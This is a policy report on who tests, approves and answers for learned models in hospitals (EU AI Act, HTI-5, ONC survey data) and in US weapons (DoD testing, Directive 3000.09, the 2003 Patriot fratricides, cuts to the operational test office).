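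- 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as emergency patient triage. Ecoseven's *AI Act e Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports this postponement.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, likewise gives 2028 as the year in which the Act takes full effect.

A separate European Commission proposal from December 2025 would exempt medical devices from direct application of most of the high-risk duties. A hospital signing a contract that runs past 2028 should not assume the current text will still apply.

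*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive and that the amendments mostly gave EU lawmakers more time. In medicine, the device regulation already requires the company to produce clinical evidence and monitor its product, but it requires much less of hospitals. The Act therefore adds more to the duties of the hospital, as deployer, than to those of the company, and patients in Munich will wait longest for the hospital's new duties to apply. National rules on operating medical devices apply in the meantime.

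### What federal rules ask of an American hospital

The Kansas hospital has one federal duty whether or not the FDA has reviewed the model. Under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, health providers that receive federal money may not discriminate on grounds such as race, sex, age or disability. The regulations apply this ban to tools that support decisions about care. Since May 2025, a hospital must also make reasonable efforts to find tools that use such characteristics as inputs and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool it finds.

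A sepsis model that uses a patient's age is one of these tools. In Tuttle and colleagues' test, Epic's newer model missed a much larger share of cases among young patients than among old ones. The difference may be lawful, but a hospital that knows about it should be able to explain how it responded.

Searching a model's inputs will not reveal every bias, because a model can be biased without using a characteristic such as race, as Optum's cost model was. The general ban on discrimination covers such a model, but a hospital that only searched the inputs for race would have missed the bias. The rule also does not require a model to be accurate. If the sepsis score misses two-thirds of cases in every group, it is dangerous, but the hospital may have no discrimination to correct.

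What counts as a reasonable effort depends partly on the hospital's resources and on what the developer has told it. Since January 2025, another federal rule has required certified health record software that supplies a predictive model to give users 31 facts about the model, including who funded it, which patients it is meant for, what data it was trained on and how well it performed in validation. Developers must also manage the model's risks.

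Those requirements end on 28 December 2026, when the final rule, known as HTI-5, takes effect, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Department of Health and Human Services*. ONC had proposed in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria and to "fully remove" the model card requirements. Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that the final rule removes only 14 criteria, but it still removes the model card requirements. Developers also avoid federal certification audits of how they monitor for drift, Pennic (2026) notes in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. The $1.55 billion is the estimated saving from the whole rule, not just from removing model cards.

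*Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) sets out ONC's reasons for removing the model card requirement. ONC said that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the nondiscrimination rule. Most public comments opposed the removal, some on the ground that the cards' real readers are a hospital's purchasing, governance and safety teams.

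The opponents have the better argument. A purchasing committee may need to know about a model's training data even if a night nurse has no interest in it. ONC also relies on the FDA, but the FDA doesn't review some of this software, which leaves the nondiscrimination rule as the only federal minimum for it. The loss shouldn't be exaggerated, however, because a model card contains the developer's own figures. Epic's figures for its first sepsis model were far better than the result at Michigan, so hospitals would have needed to run their own tests anyway.

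After December, a hospital that wants these facts has to ask for them. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 items into the purchase contract and requiring them again at each update. A large hospital group can probably insist on this. The Kansas hospital has less bargaining power and may have to join other small hospitals to get the same terms.

Nonalgorithmic also advises hospitals to record how often staff override a model's output. It gives the example of a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether the programme will pay for treatment. Of every 100 requests in Texas, the software approved 62 and clinicians then approved 22 of the remaining 38, bringing the approval rate to 84%. The public learned this from records that a campaign group obtained through a lawsuit. A hospital can collect the same figures for its own models and review them monthly.

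The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, has tried to fill some of the gaps in federal rules. In September 2025 it published guidance with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and academic group. The guidance recommends that hospitals set up formal oversight of AI, assess risk and bias, monitor quality after deployment, train staff and report safety problems confidentially. It also covers privacy, data security and telling patients about AI. Hospitals would do well to follow it, but the Joint Commission issued it as voluntary advice, not as a condition of accreditation.

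### What hospitals report doing

The best national evidence on whether hospitals do this work comes from an annual survey that ONC funds and the American Hospital Association runs. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI within their health record systems, up from 66% the year before. Use was 96% among hospitals with 400 or more beds and 59% among those with fewer than 100. It was 86% among hospitals that belonged to a larger system and 37% among independent ones.

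ONC asked hospitals that used predictive AI whether they had evaluated it. Its headline figures count a hospital as having done so even if it checked only a few of its models.

| Type of check, 2024 | Any models | All or most models | "Don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after deployment | 79% | 58% | 18% |

The last column shows that about one in seven respondents could not say whether anyone had checked the accuracy of their hospital's models. The survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology, typically the chief information officer, so either nobody had checked or the results had not reached that person. Only about 3% of hospitals reported that they had not checked.

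*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, Health Affairs, 2025) analysed the 2023 survey and found that 61% of hospitals using predictive models had evaluated them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% for bias. ONC's figures for the same year are higher, at 80% and 73%. The two analyses probably count different things, because ONC's figures for hospitals that checked all or most of their models, 63% and 44%, are almost the same as those in Health Affairs.

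The share of hospitals that checked all or most of their models for bias is more useful to a patient than the share that checked any, because a patient exposed to one model gains nothing from the hospital's having checked another. Between 2023 and 2024, the share that checked all or most models rose from 44% to 57%, while the share that checked any hardly changed.

Both sets of figures are probably too high, because only 51% of hospitals responded in 2024 and those that had neglected their models had less reason to respond. ONC adjusted the results for size, ownership and several other characteristics, but it could not adjust for how diligent hospitals were. The answers also don't show how good the checks were. A hospital that tested its sepsis model on 20 cases can give the same answer as one that tested it on 2,000.

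The survey also can't show whether the model cards helped. Hospitals answered it between April and September 2024, before developers had to provide them.

Small hospitals were less likely to use models, and those that did were less likely to evaluate them. Nong and colleagues similarly found that local evaluation was more common at hospitals that had high operating margins, belonged to health systems or built their own models. A patient at the Kansas hospital is therefore less likely to be scored by a model, but if she is, the model is less likely to have been tested there.

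### Several accountable bodies, or no owner

ONC also asked who was accountable for evaluating predictive AI. Hospitals could name more than one body, and 74% did. A quarter named four.

| Accountable for evaluation | Share of hospitals using predictive AI |
|---|---|
| Committee or task force for predictive AI | 66% |
| Division or department leaders | 60% |
| Clinical decision support committee | 56% |
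| Designated senior executive | 55% |
| IT staff | 41% |
| None of these | 3% |

ONC sees a parallel with finance, where good practice is to have "three lines of defense" for quantitative models: front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors. Each has a different job, and later ones can catch what earlier ones miss. In a hospital, a department head might judge whether the sepsis alert is useful on the wards, IT staff might check that laboratory results reach the model on time, and a committee might examine the model's accuracy.

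The opposite view is that when everyone is responsible for a task, no one takes responsibility for it. For example, a department head may assume that the AI committee has tested the model, while the committee assumes that the department would have reported any problems.

How much additional reviewers help depends on how carefully and independently each one works. Suppose one careful committee finds 70% of the serious faults in new models. Three equally careful bodies working independently would together find 97%. But if each relaxes because it knows the others are looking, and finds only 35%, the three together would find 73%, hardly more than one careful committee. If all three simply read the vendor's report, they will miss the same faults, and the second and third reviews will add nothing.

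The survey had no questions about whether the bodies did different work or which of them could switch a model off, so it can't show which of these descriptions fits most hospitals. The most worrying result is that 45% of hospitals did not name a senior executive. A committee can examine a model thoroughly, but it may meet only once a month, and someone has to be able to act as soon as an alert stops working.

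A hospital can have several people check a model and still make one person its owner. For the sepsis model, the Kansas hospital could name its chief medical officer as the owner, with authority to suspend the alert, and give IT staff and the department head separate written tasks with dates. Anyone investigating a failure could then see which task had lapsed. The courts would decide whether the hospital must also pay for the harm.

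### Duties that no one clearly holds

Some necessary work still falls between the parties, especially for American models that are not devices.

| Work | Why no one clearly has to do it | Who is best placed |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming that a model is exempt from FDA review | The developer judges its own product | FDA |
| Testing an exempt model at each hospital before use | The nondiscrimination rule covers bias, not accuracy in general | Hospital |
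| Checking the hospital's threshold and muting rules | The FDA reviews the manufacturer's settings, and a committee may approve the product only once | A named clinician at the hospital |
| Announcing updates to an exempt model | The contract may not require it | Developer |
| Monitoring an exempt model's performance | The federal requirement for developers to manage risk ends in December 2026, and the Joint Commission's advice is voluntary | Hospital, with data from the developer |
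| Showing that patients do better | Clearance seldom requires it, and one hospital has too few patients | Developer, through independent researchers |

Monitoring is unsettled even for devices, and in 2025 the FDA was still asking the public how best to measure their performance in use.

The Kansas hospital is best placed to measure the model's performance, but it may not be able to do so alone. If it admits 2,500 patients a year and 3% have sepsis, it sees only 75 cases, too few to estimate the model's sensitivity precisely. The company could combine results from dozens of similar hospitals and give each a much more precise estimate. No federal rule requires the company to do this for an exempt model, so the hospital would have to ask for it before signing the contract.

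## Testing weapons that contain learned models

Weapon testers may have even fewer cases to work with than a small hospital, because they must stage each one with crews, targets and a test range. They must also prepare for an enemy who will try to make the model fail. But armed forces, unlike most hospitals, have dedicated test organisations that do not answer to the people buying the equipment. The United States publishes fairly detailed rules for these organisations.

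### Who tests, who signs and who receives the results

Suppose the US Army is buying a drone whose model recognises tanks. Four parties test it or check the testing.

| Party | What it tests | What it signs or delivers | Reports to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | The model and other parts as it builds them | Test data and results that the contract requires | The Army's programme manager, who runs the purchase |
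| Developmental testers | Whether the drone meets its technical requirements | Developmental test results | Programme manager |
| Operational test agency | Whether soldiers can do their job with it in realistic conditions | Operational test plan and evaluation | The Army's leadership, not the programme manager |
| Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | Whether the operational testing was adequate and what it showed | Approval of test plans, and an independent report | Defense Secretary and Congress |

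Developmental testers might measure how often the model recognises a tank from two kilometres away. The Air Force Test Center does much of this work for the Air Force, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023). Operational testing takes place in conditions closer to combat. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) requires tests with trained operators and a version like the one troops will receive, in extreme weather and against the threats the weapon is likely to meet.

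The programme manager draws up the overall test strategy, and the service must approve it. If the programme is under Pentagon oversight, the Director and the under secretary for research and engineering must also approve it, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*. Before operational testing starts, the service certifies that the weapon is ready. If developmental testers knew that the drone's model made errors in snow and the drone went on to operational testing anyway, an inquiry can find out who signed the certificate.

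Weapons testing is stricter than FDA review of a medical device because government testers run the weapon themselves. But the testers only advise, so an official who fields a weapon after an unfavorable report is responsible for that decision. The testers are responsible for giving the official an accurate report in time.

### What the Pentagon's rules require

The main American rules for weapons, including drones, that select targets or suggest them to an operator are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. The rules do not apply to unarmed aircraft or other systems that are not weapons. A model that scores people from their phone records and passes names to officers planning air strikes could therefore fall outside the directive, even though people may die because of its scores.

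For a weapon that the directive covers, the service has to:

- verify the hardware and software, and run realistic developmental and operational tests, including an analysis of behaviour that nobody anticipated;
- establish that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures;
- confirm that any AI in it is as robust as the design requires;
- confirm that developers can quickly reprogram its algorithms with new data.

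These duties hold even for weapons that the Director does not oversee. (The directive also requires a legal review, and a senior review for certain autonomous weapons.)

Any change to the weapon after its first operational test requires enough testing to show that the change has not degraded critical safety features. Each new or revised *operating state* requires additional tests, and a change in how the weapon moves between states may require a new operational test of the whole system. The directive defines an operating state only as a variable or vector that reflects the system's status, and it does not mention learning.

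Retraining is clearly a further change, so it requires some testing, but it is debatable whether it also creates a new operating state. A drone changes state in the ordinary sense when it switches from searching to tracking, whereas retraining changes the weights that affect how it does both. Under the directive, the Director decides how much retesting to order. A service could avoid the dispute by stating in the contract that any change to the weights counts as a new operating state.

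The directive sets no maximum failure rate either. It requires "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will rarely attack something its commander did not intend, which means reducing such attacks to acceptable levels, not to the lowest level possible. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Until someone sets a threshold for the drone, testers can report its failure rate but cannot judge whether that rate is acceptable.

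The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) gives operational testers more detailed instructions and divides the data for a learned model into four sets.

| Data set | Purpose | Available to developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Train the model | Yes |
| Validation | Check learning and adjust the training settings | Yes |
| Test | Measure the finished model's abilities and limits | Yes, shared with testers |
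| Independent test | Measure performance on realistic cases, including unfamiliar conditions and faulty inputs | No |

("Validation" has a narrower meaning here than in medicine.)

The independent set serves much the same purpose as external validation in a hospital. Developers cannot tune the model to cases they have never seen, and the set must not share any case with the other three. It should also grow over time. A secret set of easy pictures would be no better than a public one, so testers are responsible for making the set realistic.

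The manual also requires them to test the model inside the weapon. It warns that engineers may have to compress a model to fit a drone's small computer, which can alter the model's behaviour. It also warns that training twice on the same data can produce two different models, so a good test result for one does not guarantee a good result for the other.

The manual excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. A service that wants to field a drone trained by reinforcement learning must still satisfy the directive, but without the manual's instructions. Developmental testers can use the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) and a companion on autonomous systems, which followed in September 2025. *Developmental Test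 & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, from the same office, acknowledges that comprehensive testing of many AI components has become difficult and that the methods are still emerging.

### What a clean test record shows

A drone with a fairly high failure rate could attack the right target in all of 30 trials by luck. If its true failure rate is p, the probability that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)^n. A drone that fails 5% of the time has a 21% chance of passing all 30 trials, and one that fails 10% of the time has a 4% chance.

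Testers can calculate the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record. By convention, this is the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

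| Trials without a failure | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 60 | about 5% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |

One failure in n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so testers would need about 4,700 trials to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000.

An army might manage thousands of live trials with a cheap drone, but hardly with an expensive missile. It can run the model on thousands of recorded images, which tests how well the model recognizes tanks but doesn't test the whole weapon. It can also simulate attacks, and under the directive testers must do so whenever feasible. If the attacks are simulated, the bound applies only to the simulation, and live trials are most useful for checking whether the simulation predicts real results. Neither simulation nor live trials will reveal a problem in conditions that nobody thought to include.

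The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Video frames from one flight share the same weather, ground and vehicles, so thirty flights that each produce 100 frames do not amount to 3,000 independent trials.

Testers can save effort by combining results from contractor, developmental and operational tests. The Department of Defense encourages this but requires testers to review whether later changes to the hardware or software have affected the earlier data. If three successive models each complete ten trials without a failure, the results count as 30 trials of the newest model only if somebody can show that retraining left the relevant behaviour unchanged. The newest model's ten trials alone are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%.

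### Many conditions, an adaptive enemy and frequent retraining

Suppose the drone must work over six types of terrain, in five kinds of weather and four seasons, at three times of day, from three heights, and against four kinds of camouflage. That makes 4,320 combinations. The manual suggests combinatorial testing, in which testers choose trials so that, for example, every pair of conditions occurs at least once. This would take at least 30 trials, because there are 30 pairings of terrain and weather. Those trials could easily miss a failure that occurs only when snow, netting and a low sun coincide.

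Conventional software also has many combinations of conditions to test, but an engineer can read the code to see which conditions affect the result and concentrate the tests on those. A learned model's performance may depend on something no one suspected, as with the wolf classifier that responded to snow.

Adversaries will also look for a model's failures. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019) point out in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* that many large models are public, so an adversary can download one and study its weaknesses. If a defence company adapts that model by retraining only a small part of it, the weaknesses are likely to remain.

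A failure rate measured on ordinary cases can understate how often a weapon will fail against an enemy who knows its weaknesses. Say a drone fails only when a tank carries a particular pattern of netting, and 1 in 100 tanks in the tests has it, so testers measure a failure rate of 1%. If an enemy discovers the weakness and puts the netting on every tank, the drone becomes useless against them. Some testers should therefore play the enemy, search for failures and report those results separately, because an average over all trials would hide them.

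*Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) explains that armed forces have good reason to retrain models on current battlefield data, but that testing a model can take longer than developing its successor. If testing takes eight weeks and the developer retrains the model every two weeks, the tested version is four versions old when the report appears. Small changes to the training data can also alter a large model's behaviour in ways that are hard to interpret, so testers cannot assume that the newest version behaves like the one they tested.

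Waiting for a full test also carries risk, because an old model that was not trained on the enemy's latest camouflage may be more dangerous than a new one that has been tested less. One compromise would be to adapt the change plans that the FDA and device manufacturers agree on. Before fielding the weapon, the service could list the updates it expects and state how large a change in test results would trigger new live trials. It would then run every new version on the independent test set and on all past failures. It would also have to name the person who can stop an update.

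### Patriot in 2003

Some of these problems are older than learned models. Patriot, an American air defence system whose software used rules written by people, shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members, after the system misclassified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot, after the system misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

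A British board of inquiry examined the first case and reported in 2004. Patriot's rules classified an object as an anti-radiation missile partly by its flight path and partly by the absence of a reply to an electronic identification signal. The rules were broad enough to fit many kinds of missile from around the world, rather than being tailored to the threat known to exist in Iraq. The Tornado fitted them as it descended towards its airfield, and its identification equipment had probably failed. The battery's crew believed a missile was coming at them and fired. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

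Broad criteria make sense when there are many enemy missiles in the air and few friendly aircraft, but the reverse was true in Iraq. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. With so many friendly aircraft in view of so many radars, even a very low error rate was likely to kill someone.

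Two losses in 41,000 sorties is a rate of about 1 in 20,000. By the 3/n rule, testers would have needed about 60,000 trials without a loss to show beforehand that the rate was lower than that. But they could have discovered the weakness without measuring the rate. A single trial in which a friendly jet descended towards a battery and did not reply to its signals could have revealed that an ordinary landing matched the criteria.

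The Defense Science Board said that the identification system had already performed poorly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a fix. It also criticised the largely automatic procedures and the training that taught crews to trust the software. Feldman and colleagues also list trust in the system as a contributing factor.

The British board named many causes. The right-hand column shows who was in a position to correct each of them.

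| Cause | Who could have corrected it |
|---|---|
| Classification criteria too broad | US Army and Patriot's developers |
| Firing rules and training that favoured quick action | US Army |
| Battery operating without its normal link to headquarters | US Army commanders |
| Fault in the Tornado's identification equipment | Royal Air Force and the equipment's makers |
| Routes and airspace rules that did not keep aircraft safe | Coalition air planners |

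Both inquiries looked for causes and remedies rather than for someone to punish. Their findings do not support holding the crew solely responsible, since they had little time and had learned to trust the system. The most serious lapse was probably the failure to act on what the exercises had shown, because by then people knew of a weakness that could kill their own side. Investigators could at least read the rule that the Tornado had matched, which they could not have done with a learned model.

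### The cuts to the operational test office

A warning from an exercise is more likely to lead to a fix if an independent office can report it to the programme manager's superiors. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 for that purpose, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun, the Sergeant York, failed its tests.

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ended its contractor support. His memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), cites an internal review that found the office did redundant and non-essential work that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. Hegseth expected to save more than $300 million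 a year. Sources cited in Albon's *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (2025) gave another reason, that the office had planned to oversee testing of Golden Dome, the president's missile defence project. The memo does not mention Golden Dome.

Published figures for the office's earlier size differ. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) put it at 94 people. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that GAO, the congressional auditor, counted 126 civilian posts, 20 of them vacant. The office has since regained some posts, and GAO's breakdown by subject area shows 45 authorised civilian posts in January 2026.

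The office's oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes in 2024 to 173 in 2025, though some were removed because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, not because of the cuts. If the list has stayed at 173, the office had about two programmes per authorised civilian post before the order, nearly six just after it, and just under four by January 2026.

The office also lost expertise, which those averages do not show. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that staff told auditors they had taken on programmes in fields they did not know, and that troops were more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. Ending the contractor support also disrupted access to test data for about two months. Much of this evidence is the staff's own account of the risks, and they have an interest in a larger office, but they are also best placed to know which tests no one is checking.

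Former officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* accepted that the cuts could speed up fielding, but warned of losing independent oversight. In an August 2026 letter (U.S. Senate, 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked Hegseth to reverse the cuts, complaining that the Pentagon had produced no analysis to justify them or the estimated saving. Without that analysis, outsiders cannot tell whether the eliminated work was redundant.

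The letter also objects that the office removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website, which Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*. The law that Warren and Norcross quote requires the Director to give Congress an unclassified version of any restricted report. The quoted passage does not mention a website, but Warren and Norcross say that Congress always intended the public to see an unclassified version.

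The cuts matter particularly for learned models because the directive relies on the Director to decide how much retesting a changed weapon needs. The services also develop some weapons by a faster route, the middle tier of acquisition, and by February 2026 the Director's office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 such projects. Its staff told GAO that the services could use this route to avoid some operational tests. The services would still have to test a learned model in a project the office doesn't oversee, but nobody in the office would check how well they had done it.

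### Standard methods and earlier review

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered national security agencies to adopt AI faster. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing and evaluating AI. The defense secretary had to work through the head of the National Security Agency. Two White House officials would review the methods, which would be published only "where appropriate".

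Common methods would let one service compare its results with another's. They would not by themselves provide more trials or set an acceptable failure rate, and outside experts cannot criticise them if they stay secret.

The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially change an AI system on which troops depend without the government's knowledge and approval. This could help with retesting, because a contractor that retrained the drone's model would need approval before sending out the new version, and officials could ask for test results first.

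The memorandum also ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, so anyone applying the 2023 text should check whether a newer version has replaced it. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a hasty revision and asked what the Pentagon would do to limit them if the new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026). The 2023 directive assigns guidance on testing AI in weapons to the Pentagon's chief AI officer, whose organisation has since become the Super Intelligence Office. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that experts want the office to tell the public more about its work.

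In September 2026, Wood and Hamilton proposed a different way to save time, by placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, where they could comment on a weapon while engineers were still designing it. Review would run alongside development instead of starting at the end, when a defect may force engineers to rework every version built on top of it. For example, an adviser might notice in the first month that the drone's training images contain no civilian tractors. Companies would choose whether to ask for advice, and the advisers would have no new powers of oversight.

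The idea fits advice the Pentagon received in December 2025, when a GAO report recommended testing in repeated rounds and involving testers while a programme is still planning its purchase. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of the report's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. According to Warren and Norcross, it had carried out none of them by August 2026.

Early advice would help most with problems that an experienced person can spot in the data or the design. It would not reduce the number of trials needed to show that failures are rare. An adviser who has spent a year helping a company improve its drone may also find it hard to judge it impartially. The service should therefore have someone else do the final evaluation, and the operational testers should keep their independent test set from both the advisers and the company.

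## Approving a weapon and authorising its use

Testers can report how often the Army's tank-recognising drone attacks the wrong target, but other people decide whether soldiers may use it. A lawyer has to find that soldiers can use it lawfully, three senior officials may have to approve it, and a commander has to order each mission. These people depend on one another for information. For example, if the lawyer approves the drone only for open desert, that limit protects people only if the commander knows about it.

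### Legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires any member state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but its own rules require a similar review. Directive 5000.01, the Pentagon's general policy on buying weapons, assigns this review to an authorised Defense Department lawyer.

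The lawyer has three main questions. Does a treaty ban this kind of weapon, as one bans blinding lasers? Does the weapon cause more suffering than any military purpose could justify? And can soldiers direct it at a military target, or will it hit soldiers and civilians alike?

The last question is the hardest for a drone with a learned model, and the lawyer needs test results to answer it. The law sets no error rate above which a weapon counts as indiscriminate. Suppose tests show that the drone mistakes 1 in 20 tractors for a tank. These errors hardly matter in an empty desert, but they could kill many farmers at harvest time. The lawyer can approve the drone on condition that commanders keep it away from farmland, and the testers then have to report how it performs in the places where it may still be used.

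Each government reviews its own weapons, and Article 36 does not require it to publish the result. This is similar to letting a software company decide whether its own product is exempt from FDA review, although the people most at risk from a weapon live in another country.

A retrained model may also need a new legal review. For weapons with autonomous functions, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires a legal review of modifications as well as new purchases, but it does not say how large a modification must be to require one. A lawyer who approves the drone should therefore record which version of the model produced the test results, and how much worse a later version may perform before it needs another review.

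### Which weapons need senior review

Directive 3000.09 adds a policy review by senior officials for some autonomous weapons. An *autonomous* weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A *semi-autonomous* weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, but a model of tank is not.

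| Hypothetical system | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that attacks only the tank its operator has marked | No | Semi-autonomous |
| Drone that searches an area and attacks any tank of a certain model | Yes | The operator selected a type, not a specific group |
| Ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while a sailor supervises | No | Supervised defence against objects |
| Guard-post gun that selects and fires at people | Yes | The exemption for supervised defence covers only objects |
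| Jammer that selects enemy drones and blocks their signals | No | Non-lethal and directed at objects |
| Model that scores people and passes names to officers | No | Not a weapon system |

A weapon is still semi-autonomous if a learned model finds, identifies and ranks possible targets and times the shot, as long as an operator decides which targets to attack. A drone would therefore not need senior review if its operator glanced for two seconds at each target boxed on the screen and approved them all, even though the model would in practice be choosing most of the targets.

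The exemption for supervised defence is understandable, because nobody has time to consult a committee, or even to think for long, when missiles are approaching. But it would probably cover a system such as Patriot, which killed three friendly airmen in 2003 while defending against missiles. Such weapons still need a legal review and realistic tests, but three officials outside the service don't have to review the arrangements for human judgement, which failed in the Patriot cases.

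The service that wants the weapon usually decides whether it is exempt. It may ask a Pentagon working group for advice, and Pentagon buying rules are supposed to require a written record of each exemption, made before formal development and again before fielding. An investigator should ask for that record first, since it shows who decided that no one else needed to review the weapon.

### Who signs, and who can waive the review

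Senior review takes place twice. All three officials must approve each time.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
| Human judgement | The design allows for it | Demonstrations have shown that the controls and training allow for it |
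| Tests | Plans are in place | Testers have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions |
| Legal review | Preliminary | Complete |
| Correcting and monitoring | Not yet required | Engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly, and someone monitors changes in its data and use |

Requiring three signatures makes it harder for one enthusiast to get a weapon approved. However, the directive does not say which official answers for which finding, so each could assume that another had read the test report closely. The signing memo could fix this by assigning each finding to one official.

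An approval covers only what the officials reviewed. A later version needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures differ enough to put it outside the original approval. Somebody has to judge whether retraining has changed the system that much. It would help if the officials approved the drone for stated conditions and a stated maximum error rate, because a tester could then measure whether the retrained version stays within them.

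In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials in the table may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality still apply after a waiver, but the senior reviewers no longer check that both were done.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) lists what the defense secretary must tell the congressional defence committees:

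- any change to the directive, within 30 days, with the reasons for it;
- the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, in a yearly report until the end of 2029;
- any waiver of the directive.

The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* requires notice of a waiver within 30 days, including the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. Troops could therefore use the weapon for a month before the notice arrives. The section also adds legal reviews to the yearly report, so the committees can compare what the lawyers approved with what the forces deployed.

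The public knows much less. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that, over months of questions, officials declined to say which weapons had gone through the process. The directive requires approval for fully autonomous offensive weapons, but Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 text, said that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", as Breaking Defense reported. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* therefore infers too much when it reads the directive as meaning that the US military does not currently authorise such weapons. Outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has approved one.

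### The commander's order

Once a weapon is in service, the directive requires commanders to use it consistently with its design, testing and approval, and with its operators' training. They must also follow the law of war and their rules of engagement. A commander who sends the drone into farmland after the lawyer excluded farmland has broken this duty, even if the drone hits only tanks.

A weapon's settings can determine which duties apply. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. Its American maker, Anduril, has a chief executive who said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. Under the directive, a commander may not switch a weapon like this from operator approval to independent attack unless the senior officials have approved that use or an exemption covers it. The switch may take seconds,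 so the software should log who made it.

Every weapon under the directive must allow the people who command and operate it to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service, the phrase refers to broader human decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. It doesn't require a person to approve each shot, although many people think it does. The US government explained in a 2018 paper that the appropriate level varies with the weapon, the type of warfare and the circumstances.

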